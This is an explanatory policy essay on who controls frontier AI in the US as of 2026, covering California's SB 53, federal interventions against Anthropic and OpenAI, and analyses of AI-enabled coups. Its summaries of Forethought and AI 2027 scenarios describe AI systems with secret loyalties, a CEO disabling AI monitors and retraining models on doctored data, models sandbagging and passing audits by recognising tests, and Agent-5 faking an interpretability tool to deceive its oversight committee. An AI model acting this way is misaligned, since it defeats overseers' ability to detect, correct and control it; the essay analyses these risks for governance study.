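# Who should control a frontier AI system: executives, committees, legislatures and the public

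## What controlling a frontier AI system means, and who does it now

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the tools and computers it runs on. In the United States, a few companies build these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They begin by training a model, which means using a very large body of data to adjust a vast set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, so much of the control depends on who holds the copies. California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning.

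The controller of a frontier AI system is the person or body whose decision about it is final in practice, even if formal rules name someone else. In June 2026, OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 and offered it first to a small group of vetted partners because the US government had asked it to, according to *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, a Reuters report in TechCentral. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) saw no legal basis for such interventions. In her view, they relied on official pressure and on companies probably guessing that resisting would hurt them more than complying. OpenAI's own rules put its leadership in charge of the launch, but in practice the government controlled it.

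### Six decisions

Controlling a frontier AI system means deciding whether to start a training run, whether to use the resulting model inside the company, whether to release it, who gets its restricted capabilities, what instructions it follows, and when to suspend it or shut it down. One person can hold all six powers, or they can be split among as many as six bodies.

Starting a training run commits chips, money and months of work. The run itself can also be dangerous, because companies now train models as agents, which take actions on real computers while they learn. In October 2026 three federal bodies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published ten voluntary practices for this stage. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include doing a structured risk assessment before a run begins,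 and starting or resuming the run only when leadership is satisfied. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches its "High" threshold, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical", even if the company never plans to release it.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. Staff use it to write code and run experiments, including for work on the next model. Release gives people outside the company access to the model, to varying degrees. The company can sell access while keeping the weights on its own servers, or it can publish the weights, after which it has no practical way to recall them.

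Companies also release one model in different versions. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. The company designed Fable for the general public and lifted some safeguards in Mythos, which goes only to selected organisations. Choosing those organisations is therefore a separate power from releasing the model. It determines which hospitals, banks or ministries get the stronger tool for finding software vulnerabilities.

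The instructions a model follows come partly from training and partly from text that the company places before the user's request. Customers can usually add their own instructions within the company's limits. When the company changes its instructions, the change reaches every user at once, and users may have no way to see it. Legislators have paid little attention to how companies choose these instructions. SB 53 requires a company to publish a new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, but the company can keep the instructions private.

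A company can easily shut a model down while it holds the only copies of the weights, but doing so is close to impossible once other people have them. SB 53 therefore requires large companies to describe how they protect unreleased weights. They must also report "critical safety incidents", but unauthorised access to the weights counts as one only if death or injury results, so a company whose weights are stolen may have nothing to report under that heading if it sees no harm yet. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), proposes a wider reporting duty that would cover unauthorised access to sensitive weights whether or not it causes harm.

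### Who can hold the decisions

Executive control is control by one person at the head of a hierarchy, such as a chief executive or a president. Under committee control, a small body, the oversight committee, must approve decisions or can stop them. Real arrangements mix the two. OpenAI (2025) told the governments gathered for the Paris AI summit that an internal group of safety leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, can delay a release. In May 2026, the company still described the framework behind this process as the foundation of its practice (OpenAI, 2026).

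Legislative oversight is a legislature's power to be informed, ask questions, compel evidence, grant or refuse funds, and change the law. It mostly shapes the rules under which others make decisions. SB 53 is the main American example. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, says that because companies hold most of the expertise, the law relies on them to design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. It also credits SB 53 with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois.

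A state legislature has limited power over the federal government's use of AI, though. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. Congress decides what federal agencies may do with a model, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that it had not agreed on a bill by early December 2026.

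Public accountability means that the controller has to explain its decisions to the people they affect, and that those people have some way to penalize it for a bad explanation, such as a lawsuit, an election, news coverage or switching to a rival product. It depends on the other arrangements more than they depend on it, since people cannot object to a decision they never hear about.

### Approval before, review after

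Two kinds of rule can bind whoever makes a decision. Under prior approval, the decision cannot take effect until a second person or body agrees. Under later review, it can take effect at once, but the decision-maker must report it afterwards, and someone else examines it and may be able to reverse it.

Many arrangements look like prior approval but give nobody the power to refuse. OpenAI's blueprint, for example, would require a federal evaluation before the most capable models go public, but the evaluators could only recommend changes. The developer would still make the decision and would publish how it had responded. If the evaluators missed their deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. This amounts to compulsory advance notice, which does not make the government a controller, though it might be quite valuable because a company that ignores a published warning takes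 a visible risk.

A power to stop a release also differs from a duty to approve it in what happens when nobody acts. If a committee fails to meet, a release that needs its approval waits, but one that it can only delay goes ahead. OpenAI's committee has the power to delay, so its effect depends on its members noticing the problem in time.

Which rule fits depends mainly on whether the decision can be undone. A company can withdraw a paid service or change an instruction the same afternoon, so reviewing those decisions later may be enough. Nobody can withdraw published weights. Later review also needs a penalty large enough for the company to notice. Under SB 53, only the state's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million, so one maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue even for the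 smallest of them.

### The position in December 2026

The table covers the United States. "Company leadership" means the chief executive and their delegates. The last column follows California's law.

| Decision | Who decides | Who can stop it | Whom the company must tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | Company leadership | Company board | No one |
| Use a model internally | Company leadership | Company board | California's emergency office, in periodic summaries |
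| Release a model | Company leadership | Company board; Commerce Department (foreign access) | The public, by the day of release |
| Choose who gets restricted capabilities | Company leadership, at times with federal officials | Company board; Commerce Department (foreign access) | No one, about who the recipients are |
| Set the model's instructions | Company leadership | Company board | The public, about intended uses and general limits |
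| Suspend or shut down a model | Company leadership; Commerce Department (foreign access) | Company board; a court, for a federal order | No one, unless a critical safety incident has occurred |

The Commerce Department is listed because of its export-control powers, which it used against Anthropic's models in June 2026 (Mondaq, *License To Model*, 2026). The White House is missing from the third column because the president's executive order of that month, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary review and expressly authorised no licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer could therefore decline to take part. Declining probably looks riskier than the order's terms imply, given what happened to Anthropic and to GPT-5.6.

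The federal bodies dedicated to AI have limited power. The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced in October, reports directly to him and his chief of staff. Its job is to coordinate agencies and write a report within 120 days, and Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the administration does not present it as a conventional regulator. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI (until recently CAISI), has $10 million a year and no permanent head, and it has stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). The AP article also notes that companies can limit what private evaluators see or choose not to use them.

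Some cells may change soon. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the president in September agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by January 31, 2027. An auditor who reports to the company adds one more person who knows what it is doing, but the White House statement did not set out the terms that would determine whether the auditor could stop anything.

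### Models in use before release

Neither SB 53 nor the executive order limits how long a company may use a model itself before giving it to outsiders (second row of the table). SB 53 requires a public report on a new model only when the company deploys it, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. The executive order's review period of up to 30 days is counted back from the date on which the company plans to give the model to outside partners, so a company with no such plan has no date to count from. It could therefore use its best model for months, on its own research and code, before anyone outside had seen it.

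During that time, large companies must still send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies. Cal OES runs a confidential portal for these summaries on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them, because a description of what an unreleased model can do and how well its maker guards it would be useful to a thief. But this secrecy leaves the public and most legislators relying on a few officials and on employees willing to speak up. The law that requires the summaries also protects employees from retaliation if their job is to assess or manage these risks.

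The people who work most closely with these models seem to agree that there is little outside oversight of their internal use. A former OpenAI board member told a congressional subcommittee that the government has a critical national security interest in monitoring what the leading companies are building internally, according to testimony published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Under OpenAI's blueprint, certified outside assessors would periodically examine "highly capable internal deployments". However, its clause on incident reports refers to "deployed models" without making clear whether that includes models used only by staff.

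Restrictions on release may make the problem worse. The commentator Andrew Curran, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, argued that slowing releases does not slow training, so the gap between what the public can use and what the companies have will widen. This prediction may not hold, since a company short of revenue would have reasons to release early. But his argument is sound in one respect, because a government that controls only the third decision in the list does not change who controls the first two.

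### How fast the systems change

How much a gap of some months matters depends on how quickly the models improve. The usual measure is the "time horizon" from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need. Estimates from 2026 show the horizon doubling about every four months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80% success in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and Anthropic gave roughly four in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

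At that rate, the horizon grows by about a fifth during a 30-day review and by about two thirds between two quarterly summaries. SB 53 requires companies to review their safety frameworks at least once a year, and the horizon would grow eightfold in that time. Over the two years of a Congress it would grow 64-fold, though nobody should rely on that last figure. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found a slower doubling time of about 196 days over the whole period since 2019, which would mean three- to fourfold growth per year. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) also calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with METR's current tasks, and the strongest models have reached that range. The trend may be continuing, but METR can no longer confirm it with these tasks. Task length is also only a rough guide to danger, since a short task can do great harm.

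Even the slower figure causes problems for rules with fixed dates. A committee that meets each quarter will often be discussing a model that staff have already replaced. Prior approval also becomes more burdensome, because a month's wait hurts a developer more when its rivals improve faster, which explains OpenAI's insistence on a statutory deadline for evaluators. Such a deadline favours release whenever the evaluators lack staff or computers, which is likely to happen often on $10 million a year. Tying duties to events instead of dates would partly solve these problems. For instance, a duty could apply when a company begins using a new model extensively in its own research. SB 53 already requires large companies to describe how they review risks before they take that step, but it doesn't require them to tell anyone that they have taken it.

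## The failures a control arrangement has to prevent

People who control a frontier AI system can fail in four main ways:

- They abuse it, above all by using it to take or keep power that they have no right to.
- They decide wrongly in good faith.
- They decide too late for the decision to matter.
- The system, or the company that made it, misleads them.

Preventing one failure often makes another worse. Requiring a second signature makes abuse harder but delay more likely. Telling more people what a model can do makes it harder to mislead them all, but easier for a thief to find out too. A chief executive who decides alone can withdraw a dangerous service within the hour, which protects well against delay but does nothing to stop the chief executive from abusing the system. So anyone judging an arrangement has to check it against all four failures.

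Most writing on these failures concerns AI systems far stronger than today's. Nobody has yet staged an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes power using AI in place of human supporters. The case for worrying about one therefore rests on arguments about how it could happen.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest treatment of abuse. It starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers to supply force, civil servants to carry out orders, and a large workforce to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse, leak or strike. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they were rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

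Davidson explained how a coup can succeed with little support in episode 46 of Daniel Filan's podcast, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so each tries to be on the winning side. A plotter with a tenth of the army can seize the radio station and the main government buildings, then announce that the generals support him. If nobody contradicts him, the rest of the army may obey him even though most of it preferred the old government, because asking what others think has become dangerous.

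The new ruler still needs cooperation after taking power. Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where discontent across society led a military regime to hand power back. Cooperation matters just as much in an executive coup, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his own office one by one, as happened in Venezuela. Officials, judges and party members have to go along with each step, so the leader has to give them a justification they can defend.

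### Three ways to do without them

Forethought considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and can control robots able to replace soldiers. It estimates that by 2030 companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system. It describes three ways a leader could use these copies to avoid needing supporters.

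The most direct route to a coup is to replace people with AI systems that openly obey the leader. A robot army that follows the commander-in-chief contains no soldiers who might refuse an order, and Davidson told Filan that programming robots this way might be entirely legal under current American law. The people who set this up need not be planning a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, an AI company trains a system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. If the chief executive later tells the system to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, it will obey, because doing so is not clearly illegal. In another example, the military buys robots during a crisis and has them trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying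 which takes priority.

A leader can also use AI systems with a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Forethought thinks a company's top executives are most likely to try this. A chief executive whose AI workforce obeys him could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and that generation would do the same to its successors. Eventually some of these models would reach the army. The army would test them, but they would have been disloyal since long before it bought them and could try hard to pass. Davidson says in the interview with Filan that it could be enough for 10% to be disloyal if the other 90% stay out of any constitutional crisis. Building military AI to stand aside when the law is unclear would favour whoever moves first, even though it sounds cautious.

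This is harder to do today than the argument may suggest. Researchers have trained demonstration models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but Forethought grants that such deception is currently basic and easy to discover, and that it takes enough technical work for colleagues to notice. Forethought worries that AI will take over that work, leaving few colleagues to notice. Detection methods will improve too, but auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing and may not have access to its training data.

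Finally, exclusive access is dangerous even if no army or ministry has adopted AI. A few people with sole use of the best systems could design weapons, break into military computers or plan a long political campaign, while their opponents had much weaker tools. Rising costs could leave fewer companies at the frontier, and a government might merge those that remain. Inside a company, managers may withhold dangerous capabilities from most staff while executives exempt themselves, and researchers who now need the strongest models for their work may be replaced by those models. If AI speeds up AI research, a few months' head start from using a model internally before its release could become an enormous advantage, and the people with access could tell the model to do badly on tests to hide its capabilities from outsiders.

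Forethought describes four ways to turn these advantages into military force: giving one person control of autonomous weapons through the chain of command, building secret loyalties into the weapons, hacking them, and secretly building a private force in automated factories. Only the last would work without a state army that already relies on autonomous weapons. None requires control of the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

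A leader can also combine the methods. The easiest way to build hidden loyalties into a company's products is to use an openly obedient AI workforce inside the company, and exclusive access to the best AI helps to conceal those loyalties. After the coup, the new ruler could replace even his closest allies with machines, so he would owe them nothing. Ordinary dictators have never had that freedom, so Forethought expects such a regime to be unusually stable. The remedies Forethought proposes include auditing models for hidden loyalties and sharing access to the strongest models.

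### How a company chief could take power

The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario by Alex Kastner (2025), describes a chief executive who plants a secret loyalty to himself in his company's AI. In July 2027, AI systems do most of the research at OpenBrain, a fictional company. Its chief executive fears that the government is about to push him aside. He has private use of a model that never refuses a request and keeps no record of the conversation, and he asks it whether the company's AI could serve him personally. The main obstacle is the AI monitors that watch the development process and alert human staff to anything suspicious.

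In August he pretends to be investigating spies inside the company. A few compliant employees give him the permissions he lacks, and he has the monitors disabled. Copies of his model then retrain the company's AI on a doctored dataset. The next model to come into use appears to follow the company's official rules but works for him.

Later that year, the president brings the company under government oversight by creating a committee of officials and company figures. The committee takes over the company's decisions, which it makes by vote, and removes the chief executive's special access. This ends executive control only formally, because the committee relies on a model that is already loyal to the chief executive and is building its own successor. When rival companies insist on auditing the successor, it recognises their tests and passes. The chief executive ends up ruling through a president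 who holds power in name only.

The committee gets the right powers too late. The chief executive goes from idea to finished plot in a month or two, so the whole plot could fit between two of the quarterly summaries that large companies send to California's emergency office. A committee that can only delay a release, like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, would have nothing to decide during that time, because the plot happens while the model is still in internal use.

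Members of the AI Futures Project put the probability of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming AI systems do not take over by themselves. Their estimates would be higher if they also counted a small group of plotters. These are guesses, and the highest is ten times the lowest. A reader who gives humans only a 50% chance of keeping control of AI would have to halve both figures, to 1% and 10%. Even 1% is high for an outcome this bad, so the low end justifies precautions that impose little burden. On a forum where he cross-posted the scenario, the author called it one of a few plausible stories that seemed about equally likely to him.

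The story depends on developers being able to give an AI system the goals they want, while nobody can reliably check which goals it has. The AI Futures Project admits that these two assumptions are in some tension. A chief executive who cannot inspect his model's goals cannot tell whether it is loyal or is using him for its own ends, and the group hopes this doubt will deter some people. It might, although someone already prepared to commit treason may not be stopped by one more uncertainty. The story also depends on one company having a commanding lead and a chief executive who wants power. The group thinks a government that took the danger seriously could prevent such a plot, and that doing so would be considerably easier than preventing AI systems from developing unwanted goals.

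### A committee that votes 6 to 4

OpenBrain and its committee come from an earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which describes how the next few years might go and has two endings. In this scenario, the danger comes first from the AI. OpenBrain's strongest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. By September 2027 the company's safety researchers have some signs of this. The model does better on some safety research when they add random noise to it, as if it had been holding back, and tools that read its internal activity pick up thoughts about deception. But those tools also raise false alarms, so none of this is proof.

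A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and Congress issues subpoenas. In October the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee, which includes several government employees alongside the company's leaders. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but backs off after employees protest.

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that China's leading project is only two months behind. The chief executive, feigning neutrality, proposes continuing at almost full speed with more safety training and better monitoring. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

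The members have the same evidence in both endings, and humanity survives in only one. Two members changing their minds would be enough to change the result. Six people acting in good faith could weigh one real danger against another and still decide wrongly.

The vote is fictional, so it is not evidence of how real committees behave. Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the ending that seemed most plausible to them, in which the company races on. They then wrote a second ending from the same starting point to show how humans might stay in control. A scenario like this is an argument that can show that a chain of events is coherent, or draw attention to an overlooked step, but it does not show how often such events would happen.

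After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 uses its access to the company's email and internal messages to predict what evidence would make the committee stop, and makes sure that none appears. It also builds a fake inspection tool that gives correct results in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. The committee is delighted and gives Agent-5 more autonomy. In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of keeping control, two months after the committee first met.

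Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. This seems right, because the committee's position explains most of Agent-5's influence. Its members have already decided that things are probably fine, and nearly all their information comes from a company whose computers Agent-5 helps to run. People can exploit the same weakness. In the scenario, America's allies discover that the company has shown them only glimpses of obsolete models, which it did not need a superhuman AI to do.

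After the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies about their earlier work, and the copies contradict one another. The contradictions expose the deception and provide the evidence that the committee lacked when it voted, so the company shuts Agent-4 down. A committee that insists on proof before it stops a system may therefore never get that proof, because some tests are possible only after the system has stopped. It is less clear how far to rely on this example, because Kokotajlo and colleagues call the technical assumptions in this ending optimistic.

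After the committee deals with Agent-4, it becomes a danger itself. The president merges the rival American projects into OpenBrain, and the committee now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The whole committee must approve changes to the AI's governing rules. Every member can read the records of how the others use the AI, which makes it hard for any one member to plot against the rest. People outside the committee have no such protection. During the 2028 election, the committee decides how much help each candidate gets from a superhuman campaign adviser. It treats the two parties equally, partly out of idealism and partly because a member might talk to the press. When voters ask who controls the AI, the Vice President alludes to a group of experts and adds that Congress would be too slow.

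Kokotajlo and colleagues don't think the committee's control could last. It would eventually have to give up its power or use the AI to end democracy, and they find both outcomes plausible. Much depends on whether its members disagree, because disagreement prevents any faction from turning all the AI systems to its own use and gives Congress room to act. They say neither ending is a recommendation, and the AI Futures Project later described the committee's extreme concentration of power as a "less-than-desirable" part of the story. The committee protects the country from a single ruler, but its members, at most twenty people, could still agree among themselves to keep control.

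### Objections and replies

All these accounts depend on AI becoming far more capable, and in the two scenarios this happens very fast. Forethought accepts that experts disagree about whether and when it will happen, but says that many researchers and industry leaders think it plausible within five or ten years, and that the safeguards need to be ready first. The AI Futures Project says the core of its story should carry over to slower timelines, though some parts carry over better than others. A government could fill its ranks with obedient AI systems over twenty years as easily as over two. But building an army in secret and turning a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage both require speed. Slower progress would also give auditors, courts and legislatures time to act, which the committee in the chief executive's story did not have.

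Institutions also resist, since armies test what they buy, employees talk and judges object. Forethought expects militaries to be careful but thinks that competition with rival states, or a war, would make them less so. It adds that a head of state's demand for obedience from the army's machines will seem legitimate. Davidson conceded to Filan that mature democracies have withstood military coups well. He is less reassured about executive coups, and cites Hungary as a recent case of a leader gradually removing the checks on his power.

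A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that subtle methods like manipulating social media feeds could achieve so much. The commenter guessed, with low confidence and with an AI less skilled at politics than Agent-5 in mind, that such methods would multiply a chief executive's odds of becoming dictator by ten at most. If the odds started at 1 to 1,000, they would rise to at most 1 to 100, which is alarming but still far from likely. The commenter acknowledged that the objection does not cover the other things a secretly loyal AI might do.

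Resistance works even in the scenarios. In *AI 2027*, the White House leaves OpenBrain's chief executive in place because his employees protest, and their protest matters because the company still needs them. This fits Forethought's argument, but also suggests that the danger stays limited as long as people do work that AI cannot. A company that keeps humans involved at every stage of development would move somewhat more slowly but keep that protection for longer.

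A more serious objection is that if several companies have models of similar strength, they can check one another's systems, and none can easily overpower the rest. The AI Futures Project and Forethought largely agree. The AI Futures Project assumes a commanding lead because a takeover becomes harder without one, and Forethought opposes merging the companies' work into a single national project unless other risks make it necessary. But they answer that the rivalry may not last. In the chief executive's story and in the slower ending of *AI 2027*, the government ends it by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, to move the rivals' computing power to OpenBrain. Competition also offers little protection against a head of state who buys from every company. If five companies each supplied the army with honest, well-tested AI, but every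 system put the president's orders above the law, the president alone would still control the whole force.

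## Giving the decisions to one executive

Alexander Hamilton made the classic case for a single executive in *Federalist No. 70* (1788), which defended a one-person presidency against critics who preferred an executive council. He thought one person acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" than any group, and that these qualities fade as the group grows. He also warned that colleagues with equal authority disagree, sometimes out of rivalry, and that in a war this can stall the government just when it has to act.

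Hamilton also argued that a single executive is easier to blame. When several people share a decision, each can claim that the others insisted on it, and voters cannot tell whom to remove. But voters have to find out what a president did and be able to punish him for it, so the argument depends on elections, impeachment and a fair amount of publicity. That need for publicity is in tension with Hamilton's praise of secrecy.

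Hamilton wanted a single executive to carry out laws, not to make them. He valued slow debate in a legislature because it checks the majority, and he objected to dissent mainly once a law was settled and someone had to carry it out. In frontier AI, cutting off a service that criminals are exploiting carries out a rule, but writing the instructions that a model follows with every user is closer to making one. Hamilton's reasons do little to support leaving those instructions to one person.

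### A president or a company chief

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build the most advanced AI. Part of his reasoning is about the chain of command. He compares a chief executive in charge of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to a private citizen in charge of the nuclear arsenal, and thinks the executive might be able to overthrow the government. A president at least answers to courts, Congress and voters, under institutions that have lasted more than two centuries.

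Gladstone AI's *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) focuses more on whether anyone could secure such a project, and warns that Chinese spies and saboteurs could get at its data centres. Theft of the weights would also weaken the chain of command, because the president's decisions about the system would no longer be final once a foreign intelligence service had a copy.

The comparison with nuclear weapons supports Aschenbrenner's argument less than he claims. Forethought warned that a president could use AI to replace the officials and soldiers who might refuse his orders, which he cannot do with a warhead. Moving the system from a company to the White House therefore gives it to someone who, unlike a company executive, already commands an army.

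President Trump made an unqualified case for presidential control in September 2026, when he rejected other guardrails on AI and said the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Axios reported. Hamilton's argument didn't require an exceptional president, because it relied on the public's ability to remove a bad one. Anyone designing an arrangement also has to ask how it would work under the next president, whose qualities nobody knows yet.

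The case for leaving decisions to company chiefs is more practical. They employ the people who understand the model, they can change or withdraw it the same day, and if one company makes a mistake, its rivals can still choose differently. Mark Zuckerberg came close to making this case in September, when he implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

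In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to bringing in evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation a few days earlier. Evaluators inside a company would make it harder for its chief executive to hide a decision, but the chief executive would still decide alone unless the evaluators could also block decisions.

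### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter under export-control law barring it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, reportedly with 90 minutes' notice. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

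Export-control law allows the Commerce Department to require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Under its regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule or holding a hearing. These powers suit a manufacturer that knows where it ships each part, but they became a power to switch the product off when applied to an online service that could not tell its users' nationalities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

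According to Anthropic, the government was concerned about a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that limit Fable's help with certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. In calling the problem narrow, it conceded that there was one. It also accepted that officials should have the power to block unsafe deployments, but objected to how they had used it. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the government should be able to block such deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

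Anthropic had few ways to get an outside review of the order. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually ask a court to strike down an agency's action as arbitrary. The company could apply to the department for a licence or sue on narrower grounds, such as a claim that the order violated the Constitution. A lawsuit might easily have outlasted the 18 days the controls were in force, so in practice the officials who had made the decision were best placed to correct it.

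Hamilton was right, at least in this case, that a single executive can act quickly. One department stopped a product worldwide three days after its launch, and few committees could have acted that fast. If the jailbreak was as dangerous as officials feared, the 18-day halt may have been well justified.

It is harder to say whether the order was a mistake, because the company had seen no detailed evidence that it could rebut, and outsiders knew even less. But the order fitted the danger badly. An American criminal could exploit a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and a ban based on nationality would not have stopped him. The wider shutdown did, but only because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart by nationality. It also took Mythos 5 away from the selected organisations that Anthropic had allowed to use it. Commerce could have acted almost as quickly and done less damage by demanding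 that Anthropic fix the safeguard within a day or suspend the affected functions, but an official with only 90 minutes to hear from the company is unlikely to discover such options.

### The fight over military use

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, left a much fuller record because the company sued. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove its limits on military use of its Claude models and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written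 to address.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits, on the ground that it was essential to national security. Anthropic refused on February 26.

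The next afternoon, Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to make the designation and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The federal personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the housing finance agency announced that it was ending its use too, though neither was involved in the dispute. Treasury followed within days. A disagreement over two contract terms at one department had become a government-wide ban before the weekend, which shows how quickly a hierarchy can act.

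Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, which is a strange description given the undisputed evidence about the technology. The limits existed only in the contract. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not alter the model, shut it down or see the department's prompts, so the department could have broken the contract without Anthropic knowing. The department also tested every new version and decided when to install it. In the sense used here, the department already controlled the copies it had.

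But contracts do constrain officials who mean to keep them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had suggested in December that the department phone the company in real time to ask for an exception. A commander would reasonably dislike having to do that. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military that depends on an AI supplier faces uncertainty if the supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

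This argument is strongest when the law is clear. When Congress has not yet dealt with something AI has newly made possible, the executive's own lawyers usually decide first what "lawful" means, and a court may never review a secret programme. A contract that allows all lawful uses then lets the executive largely set its own limits. But a supplier's private conditions are a poor substitute for legislation, because the department can buy from a competitor that imposes none.

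### Two courts and one record

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael dated March 2, three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael warned in the memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. In court the government stopped defending that claim and conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining reason was a lack of trust, which it based on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

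Lin held that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it the notice the Constitution requires. The designation relied on section 3252 of the military code, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system. She found that arguing openly about contract terms did not make Anthropic such an adversary. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier and rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

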